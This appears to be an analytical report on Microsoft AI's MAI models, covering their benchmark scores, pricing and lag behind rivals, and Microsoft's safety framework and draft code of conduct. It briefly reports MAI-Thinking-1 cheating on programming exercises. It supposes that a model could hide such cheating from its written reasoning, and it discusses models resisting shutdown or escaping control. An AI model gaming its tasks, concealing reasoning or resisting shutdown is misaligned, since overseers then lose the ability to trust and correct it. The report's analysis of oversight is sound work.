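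The result therefore depends on which tests Microsoft included. Without SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 would have scored 69.9% to Opus's 67.9%. Without DeepSWE, it would have reached about 93% of Opus's score.

The gap matters most to customers when failures are expensive. On average, MAI Code 2 costs about $6 less per task than Opus, or $600 less per hundred tasks, and fails about two more tasks per hundred. It is the better buy unless each extra failure costs the customer more than about $280. On work like SWE-Atlas, it would fail about 14 more tasks per hundred. If the saving per task were the same there, the break-even point would fall to about $40 per extra failure, which is less than many companies pay for an hour of an engineer's time.

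Microsoft is fairly open about its models' limits. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes the models as built for "everyday enterprise coding tasks". TrustList reports that Microsoft has not yet tuned them for fundamental scientific research or for agents that work unaided for very long periods.

### Older tests

Microsoft used the old version of FrontierCode, although Cognition had released a harder one three weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Correct solutions in the new version change an average of 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports the same models' scores on both versions, which shows how much the choice of version affects them.

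| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

SWE-2 was less than 5 points behind Opus on the old version and almost 22 points behind on the new one. MAI Code 2 scored 52.0% on the old version, between the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which kept most of its score on the new version, and SWE-2, which lost half. MAI Code 2 could plausibly score anywhere from the mid-20s to the low 40s on the new version.

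One of Cognition's figures does suggest that Microsoft tested Opus fairly on the old version. Microsoft measured Opus at 56.0%, slightly higher than Cognition's own 54.6%.

Microsoft also used Terminal-Bench 2.1, although Artificial Analysis had already moved to version 4.0. Even the best model in Artificial Analysis's October results scored 67% on that version. MAI Code 2's lead on version 2.1 may not hold on version 4.0.

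### Is it really 5% of the price?

According to DoNews' *微软编程 AI 模型* (2026), Microsoft put the average cost of a task at $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. The MAI Code 2 figure uses a temporary discount. The model costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens until 17 May 2027, and then the price doubles. At the full price, its average cost per task would be about $0.62.

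That is still only 10% of Opus's cost, but 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. So after next May, a customer who chooses MAI Code 2 over Sol will save about a fifth, rather than three-fifths, in return for slightly lower scores. OpenAI could easily erase that saving with a price cut.

According to Amplifying, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, twice MAI Code 2's full price. The difference in cost per task is much smaller, so MAI Code 2 probably uses about 1.6 times as many tokens as Sol for the same work. This estimate ignores discounts for text a model has already processed.

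The comparison with Opus also uses its most expensive setting. Customers can choose how much Opus reasons before it answers, and Aleinikov says Microsoft tested the models at their maximum settings. In Artificial Analysis' October tests, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting for $0.98 a task and 58 at its highest for $10.04. Customers with simple work could save money by choosing a lower setting, though Opus would then succeed less often on hard tasks.

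Microsoft's smaller coding model, MAI Code 2 Flash, is more competitive. It averaged 61.0% on three of the four tests, against 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, both competing small models. At the discounted price it costs about $0.05 per task, 65% of Luna's cost and 20% of Haiku's. The larger MAI Code 2 averages 67.0% on the same three tests, 6 points higher, but costs six times as much. Microsoft has tuned the small model further to make MAI Work Flash, which serves its office products, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026).

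### Were the comparators up to date?

Opus 5.5 was a fair choice for comparison. Anthropic released it on 22 September, eight weeks before Ignite, and it led Artificial Analysis' ranking in October, ahead of the more expensive Fable 5.1. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 outperformed Anthropic's earlier flagships at a lower price. But Microsoft did not compare its models with Fable 5.2, which came out eight days before the company's announcement.

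GPT-6.1 Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model. OpenAI's best model in October was GPT-6 Astra, which dated from 3 September, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI replaced both with versions 6.2 in the same week as Ignite. Microsoft could hardly have tested the new versions in time, so its percentages measure the gap to models that OpenAI has since improved.

### The security model

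Microsoft says that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E, a test of finding real weaknesses in software, at less than 2% of the cost per task. This is Microsoft's only November claim about its text models beating a rival's flagship, but the conditions of the comparison make it much weaker than it sounds.

TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) reports scores of 92.3% for Microsoft's model and 91.5% for its rival. Microsoft rightly dropped 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. On the remaining 813, its model led by six or seven tasks, too few to show which model is better. Microsoft also allowed the rival only half the reasoning budget, and more time to reason would probably have raised the rival's score.

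The cost claim is also hard to interpret. Microsoft lists its model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, exactly a hundredth of the prices it lists for the rival. But customers cannot buy the model at those prices, because Microsoft will offer it only inside its security products, starting in mid-December. The prices may reflect what the model costs to run, but no customer has yet had to decide whether the model is worth the money.

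Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, independently tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network is the institute's hardest so far, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute turned off the models' security safeguards for the test and has not yet tested other companies' models on the network. Breaking into a defended network takes much broader ability than finding bugs, though a small model that finds bugs well may be exactly what a security team wants.

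MAI Cyber 2 Flash's predecessor, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, was built on MAI-Thinking-1 and also relied on OpenAI. In July Microsoft reported that the model, combined with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a related test, against 85.6% for the best rival. According to CBINEWS' *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), Suleyman said the Microsoft model handled up to 90% of the requests and passed the rest to the larger GPT-5.4. If those were the hardest ones, as seems likely, Microsoft still needed OpenAI for the requests where a frontier model matters most.

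In September Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index, an independent measure that combines three tests of how well AI agents find and fix security weaknesses. IBM and Nvidia were among its launch partners, but Microsoft was not.

### Excel and GitHub Copilot

Microsoft's comparisons from live products are in some ways better evidence than its test scores, because they involve customers doing real work. Microsoft relied on user feedback for its July claim that a MAI model matched GPT-5.6 at common Excel tasks.

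OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, only two weeks before Microsoft's post, according to claudefa.st's *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. But GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and Microsoft did not say which one it meant. A small model is also most likely to match a big one on common tasks. If most people ask Excel to add up a column or draw a simple chart, both models will usually get it right and users won't notice a difference.

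Microsoft retrained its coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, for Excel. The model was a sensible starting point because a coding agent can already use tools, check the result and correct its mistakes.

Suppose the task in the practice version of Excel is to find which region's sales grew fastest. The model reads the workbook and might insert a formula. The practice software runs the formula and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the model ends the attempt. A grader then scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. After many thousands of attempts, the model has learned which of Excel's tools to use and in what order. Microsoft's chart shows pass rates rising from below 72% to 86% as the company trained its coding and Excel models.

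Suleyman told Semafor in June that these training environments are games inspired by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. A game of Go has a clear winner, but office work often has no clear measure of success. For example, software can check whether a total is correct, but it can't easily measure whether a chart is clear. Suleyman said his team therefore uses some rewards that software can verify and others that need some form of judgement.

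He also stressed that a model must suit its "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Microsoft trains its models on records of how people use its own harness, GitHub Copilot. To increase that use, it told employees in some divisions that they would lose access to Anthropic's Claude Code and should use Copilot instead. Some of them saw this as cost-cutting, and Semafor's sources said the price of tokens was part of the reason.

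The approach has produced good results in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft reported in July that programmers accepted code from MAI-Code-1-Flash about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Users of the MAI model were also 6% more likely to come back on several days than users of GPT-5.4 Mini, and 11% more likely than users of Haiku. But Microsoft did not say that it had assigned the models at random. If programmers gave the MAI model easier jobs, its acceptance rate would overstate how good it is. Microsoft also compared it with two small models, not the leading ones.

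In June, MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro against 35.2% for Haiku 4.5, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash*. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8%, so a small model trained for one kind of work can come close to a much larger general one. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* describes a successor that costs a quarter as much and can run on a customer's own computer, though Microsoft recommends more than 120 gigabytes of memory.

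Frontier Tuning could bring the same method to Microsoft's customers. If a company can turn its work into scored tasks, as Microsoft did with Excel, a cheap model might learn to do that work as well as an expensive one. The company would need a reliable way to score results, which is harder for legal advice than for spreadsheets. It would also have to retrain the model when its work changed.

### What independent tests show

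There is very little independent evidence of how well Microsoft's text models perform. Two days after MAI Code 2's release, Aleinikov noted that Artificial Analysis had not yet listed it, and TrustList found no independent test of it. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) pointed out that MAI-Thinking-1 had the same problem in June.

MAI-1-preview's 13th place on LMArena is more than a year old and belongs to a model that Microsoft has since replaced.

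The best test of MAI Code 2 would be Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. It gives equal weight to FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and the question-and-answer part of SWE-Atlas, runs every task three times, and gives no credit when a model cheats. In late November its charts showed 15 of the 65 models it had tested, from nine developers, none of them Microsoft.

MAI Code 2 would probably do worse on the index than in Microsoft's tests, because the index leaves out DeepSWE, on which the model beat Opus, and keeps SWE-Atlas, on which it did worst. The index also uses the harder versions of the other two tests.

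### How many months behind?

One way to measure Microsoft's lag is to take one of its models' test scores and find when a rival's model first matched it. This gives only rough answers because few tests have scores for both companies' models, and the tests change often.

This method can test Suleyman's claim to Semafor in June that Microsoft had drawn level with the best models of a few months earlier. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released on 2 June, scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. A February comparison in Build Fast with AI (2026) includes Opus 4.6 and gives OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex 56.8%, about 4 points more than MAI-Thinking-1. So on this test Microsoft was at least four months behind, which fits Suleyman's description reasonably well.

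On other tests, his claim was too generous. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 7 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified than Opus 4.6 had by February. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 46.0%, against 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. *Microsoft MAI vs Claude* (Pritchard, 2026) put Microsoft's model ahead of Opus 4.6 only on AIME 2025, and even that seems wrong, since Microsoft's technical report shows Opus ahead there too.

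Anthropic had also released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 28 May, five days before MAI-Thinking-1 came out, according to Lushbinary (2026). AgentRanks' *AI Coding News* lists Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro as 69.2%, which is 16 points higher than that of Microsoft's model.

MAI-Thinking-1 is still Microsoft's best general model, so Microsoft has fallen about a month further behind each month since. The table gives estimates of the lag as of early December.

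| Kind of work | Microsoft's best model | Closest rival level | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | At least 10 months |
| Everyday coding | MAI Code 2 | Slightly below Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Finding software weaknesses | MAI Cyber 2 Flash (due in mid-December) | GPT-6 Astra with half the reasoning budget, September 2026 | About 3 months or more |

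The low end of the coding estimate is two months because Opus 5.5 is more than ten weeks old and MAI Code 2's average is still slightly below Opus's. The upper end is partly a guess. On FrontierCode 1.1, MAI Code 2 was one point behind the score Cognition recorded for GPT-6 Astra, which came out three months ago, but an earlier model may have already matched MAI Code 2's score. MAI Code 2 beat Opus on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, so Microsoft may have no lag on those benchmarks. On SWE-Atlas, the lag is probably longer than four months.

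Microsoft said in October that it intends to stay three to six months behind the leading models. By these estimates, it has done so in everyday coding but not in general reasoning.

### Catching up or specialising?

Microsoft may be closing the gap. In June its best model was 16 points behind Anthropic's on SWE-Bench Pro, and in November its coding model was 2 points behind on the average of four tests. The drop from 16 points to 2 overstates the improvement, because the tests differ and the June model was a general one, while the November model was a specialist. MAI-Base-2 is better evidence. It predicts text about as well as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI made generally available in July. If Microsoft's post-training is as good as OpenAI's, a finished general model released now would be about five months behind instead of ten.

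The other possibility is that Microsoft is mostly building cheap models for common jobs. This better explains the models it has released. It promotes MAI Code 2 on price, says it has not tuned the model for the hardest work, and has put most of its effort in Excel and GitHub Copilot into small models. Suleyman told Semafor that less than 1% of the world's potential users have adopted coding and reasoning models, and that belief gives him good reason to care more about price than about having the best model. The plan also makes sense for a company with hundreds of millions of office customers, most of whom rarely need the best model.

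Microsoft would not have needed a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters just to build cheap assistants for Excel. It is most likely building both frontier models and cheap ones, and the cheap ones have reached customers first.

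## What safety commitments has Microsoft attached to the goal?

Suleyman has promised that Microsoft will stop work on any AI system that might escape human control. The company also has a written procedure for finding dangerous abilities in its most capable models, and in September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for MAI models. The procedure is the most specific of these commitments, but the latest version, from February 2026, has no threshold for loss of control, which is the danger Suleyman's promise covers.

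### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman said in November 2025 that his new Superintelligence Team would build "humanist superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at every kind of task. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes narrower systems that work on particular problems, mostly within one field, with "real restrictions on autonomy". He ruled out an AI without limits that acts largely on its own, and one designed to beat people at everything.

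Suleyman ranked avoiding harm above faster progress. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep people in control. Suleyman told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

In the essay, Suleyman distinguishes containment, which means securing and controlling a system, from alignment, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. He argues that a system that keeps improving itself will always need both, and that every company and government will have to take part. He writes that nobody he has met, including safety researchers, has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee this.

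Yet he also writes that humanist superintelligence will always serve people's interests, whatever the state of safety research. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if nobody knows how to control such a system, Microsoft can't promise that its version will be controllable, only that it won't build one until somebody finds out how to control it.

Suleyman's main way around the problem is specialisation, and his best example is medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered more of the expensive tests. A system that only diagnoses illness should be easier to contain than one that can do anything. But MAI-DxO is software that coordinates other models, so it depends on their general abilities. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that helps everyone to learn, work and get things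 done, spans many fields. The 2027 goal fits specialisation even less well because it calls for general-purpose models.

### The promise to stop

According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Suleyman promised in a December 2025 television interview that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". He thought everyone should agree with this, but called it a novel position in the industry.

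It was less novel than he suggested. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below agreed limits.

The word "potential" makes the promise hard to apply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If any model capable of something similar has the potential to run away, Microsoft may already be unable to match its rivals without breaking the promise. If Microsoft waits until one of its own models has actually escaped, it will be too late for stopping work to help. A sensible trigger would fall between these two points, such as a model deceiving its testers or resisting correction during an evaluation, but Suleyman's sentence does not include one.

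The policy also does not name anyone to make the decision. Suleyman or Nadella could presumably stop a project, but Suleyman would be judging his own team's work with a public deadline to meet. A remark in an interview does not bind a company, so a successor could drop the policy without breaking any rule.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) puts a similar promise in writing. If the company finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it commits to pausing both development and deployment until its methods improve.

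Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities under the framework: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It has written thresholds for the first three, with four risk levels from low to critical. The table paraphrases the two highest levels.

| Capability | High risk | Critical risk |
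|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Real help for an expert with a new threat, or for a moderately skilled person with a known one | Real help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or a much easier path to a known one for a low-skilled person |
| Cyberattacks | Real help for a person of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks | Real help for a low-skilled person with exploiting major weaknesses, or new methods for experts to use on well-defended targets |
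| Advanced autonomy | Several days of general work without help, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the human cost |

The process starts with a check that takes fairly few resources. Microsoft runs benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, software engineering and planning, because a model that is weak at all of them is unlikely to be dangerous. It runs them during and after pre-training, after post-training and again before release. It drops a benchmark once the best models typically score 70% or more, since an easy test gives little warning.

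A model with frontier-level results gets a deeper assessment. Because a casual test can miss abilities that a determined attacker would find, testers try to bring out the most the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or running several copies together. Microsoft also brings in outside experts in some cases, and staff who are independent of the development team decide when to do so.

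If the model is rated high or critical risk, Microsoft has to reduce the risk to medium or low before release. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, or release it first to a small group of trusted users. It also has to restrict access to the weights and encrypt them. For high-risk models, these protections should stop most criminal groups and dishonest employees. Microsoft acknowledges that security practices for critical-risk models need more work. Senior executives or their delegates make the final decision on release.

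### Where the framework would be tested

A model that met the 2027 goal would probably start at the high level. Suleyman told Fortune in September that AI models can now write flawless code and breach systems (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). That description matches the high threshold for autonomy and comes close to the one for cyberattacks.

Microsoft could reduce the cyber risk by limiting who can use the model and for what. Autonomy is harder to restrict because customers are paying for it. At the medium level, a model can do only a few hours' work before it needs a person to fix complex errors. If Microsoft applied its threshold literally, it would have to hold back the kind of agent its rivals are selling. It could instead argue that monitoring makes such an agent acceptable, but it would need to explain how monitoring lowers a rating based on what the model can do.

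The framework also lets Microsoft consider how much danger a model adds beyond that of tools already available, including open-weight models. This is reasonable, since withholding a model achieves little if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. But a company that plans to follow a few months behind the leaders could nearly always say that a rival had already released something as dangerous. If every company reasoned this way, each release would make the next easier to justify.

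Microsoft would also find it hard to justify its plan to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to trusted partners if it rated the model high on any of the tracked capabilities. For high-risk models, the framework requires measures such as letting only researchers and safety and security teams access the weights of the most capable ones, and a partner with the weights could train away the model's refusals.

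The largest gap is in loss of control, which Microsoft defines as a model undermining human control until nobody can reliably direct it, change it or shut it down. This is close to what Suleyman meant by a system that runs away. Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation to the list in February 2026, but said it was still researching how to test for them before release and how much risk to accept. The pause clause could still apply, but Microsoft would have to decide mid-project, when stopping would be most expensive, how much risk is too much.

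### Which models does it cover, and does it bind Microsoft?

Microsoft runs the first check on any model covered by the frontier rules in laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶.

Training MAI-Base-1 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, including mid-training. MAI-Thinking-1 was therefore probably below both thresholds, unless reinforcement learning added more than 40% to the total. MAI-Base-2, at an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵, is well above the European one. Under its own rules, Microsoft should already have checked that model at least twice, during and after pre-training. The company has also promised to publish the risk classification of models it assesses in depth, so the finished version of MAI-Base-2 will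 be a good test of how openly Microsoft applies the framework.

The framework began as a voluntary promise, and Microsoft can rewrite it, though it has to publish important changes within 30 days. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, starting when they begin training a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If Microsoft increased its training compute by another factor of 3.8, its next base model would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and post-training could push the total past the threshold. For Microsoft's own models, the legal duty may therefore begin around the 2027 deadline.

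Safety frameworks across the industry leave a lot out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and the median company got between 16% and 21% in each area. A framework that combined the best result on each criterion would score only 54% overall. The paper also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear reason. The study predates Microsoft's 2026 revision, which filled in some details but left the thresholds for two of the five capabilities blank.

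### The draft code of conduct

The framework governs what Microsoft does with a model, while the code of conduct governs how the model should behave. Microsoft released a draft of the code for public comment on 14 September 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the 37-page draft should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

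Two of the rules directly concern human control. A model must not resist being shut down and must not hide its reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The rules support each other because people can switch off a misbehaving model only if they notice the misbehaviour, and the text a model writes while it works on a problem is one of the best places to look for it.

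Herrera describes the code as a chain of command combined with a set of constraints. In a chain of command, instructions from a higher level override those from a lower one. Suppose a bank tells its assistant to discuss only banking, and a customer asks it for medical advice. The assistant should decline if the bank ranks above the customer. The bank still can't order the assistant to deceive people if the developer's rules forbid it and rank above the bank's. The title of Hennis (2026), *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, suggests that the businesses deploying the models rank second, presumably below Microsoft.

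Microsoft still has to train models to follow the code. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, sometimes cheated on its programming exercises. A model under similar pressure could learn to leave evidence of cheating out of its written reasoning, especially if training penalized it for including such evidence. Microsoft's training reward for reasoning in English should help a little, because people can read that reasoning.

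Hennis also points out that the code applies only to Microsoft's own models, not to others it hosts. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic in July, so most people who use Microsoft's AI products are probably using models that the code does not cover. Both companies have their own safety rules.

### The safety evidence for MAI models

Long before it had a frontier model to test, Microsoft publicly promised that if it trained new and highly capable models itself, independent experts would red-team them before release (Microsoft, 2023). Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft said these tests would cover dangerous capabilities and that it would share a summary of the results with "key stakeholders", a group that need not include the public.

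The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 covers internal safety evaluations and red-teaming by Microsoft's staff and by independent testers. Microsoft AI built its own safety benchmarks and used them to measure progress during training. Its red team worked throughout development so engineers could fix problems before release. The company also tested the model's honesty.

Microsoft AI describes the balance between safety and helpfulness as a key technical challenge. A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, but nobody would want to use it. The evaluations therefore have to check both that the model answers a nurse's question about a fatal dose and that it refuses to help someone who wants to poison a person.

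The independent red-teaming is the most valuable part of this evidence. Microsoft used its internal benchmarks to steer the training, so a good score on them partly shows that the model learned what the benchmarks measure. Outside testers are more likely to try something the developers did not think of. Even so, red-teaming can find problems but can't show that none are left.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* includes a case study of how the company combined safety training with testing for its image models. According to its *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft has also formed a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities on six continents, which could give it a regular supply of outside testers.

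Outside tests would be most useful for MAI Cyber 2 Flash, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute has not yet tested Microsoft's models on its hardest simulated network. Microsoft plans to offer MAI Cyber 2 Flash only inside its own security products, which is a sensible precaution.

### Agreements with other companies

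The code came out during an unusually tense week. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed slowing AI development, and Altman had hinted at a safety agreement between companies. Nadella said Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing".

Suleyman told Fortune it was time for companies to coordinate by telling responsible third parties how capable their models are. Amodei had gone further and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Suleyman replied that several obstacles remained, such as finding a neutral evaluator and settling the details with regulators. Those difficulties are real, but none would prevent Microsoft from giving one outside group early access to its next model.

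He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety agreement. On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to carry out the accord. Microsoft was not on that list, so it has probably not joined the accord, although the list covers only companies that agreed to those two steps.

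### Does another frontier company make AI safer?

Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but the journalists Goldman and Kahn wrote after his announcement that Microsoft was joining the race for superintelligence, and Axios described the race as expensive and crowded. Five months later, Suleyman acted like a competitor in a race by setting a date for reaching the state of the art.

Another strong competitor makes it harder for the others to be careful. Suppose the leading company is ten months ahead and finds a fault that takes four months to fix. It can stop to fix the fault and still be in front. If its nearest rival is only three months behind, the company will lose the lead by stopping, and its managers will be tempted to release the model anyway. Microsoft would put this pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by following them closely, even if it never took the lead.

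The usual reply is that a careful company has to be at the frontier to have any influence. Suleyman's essay comes close to this argument. He describes a "collective action problem", in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely than safe ones, and says that solving it will take coordination between companies and governments. A company with a leading model has more to offer in negotiations because it can agree to hold something back. It can also study dangerous behaviour that weaker models don't show. If Microsoft sold a first-rate model that reliably accepted human control, its rivals could no longer claim that customers have to choose between quality and control.

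This argument would be stronger for a company with no other source of influence. Microsoft already has contracts to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with computing power and to sell their models. It could press for safety conditions in those contracts without training a frontier model, for example by refusing to host a model that resists shutdown. Extending its own code of conduct to the models it hosts would be an obvious first step.
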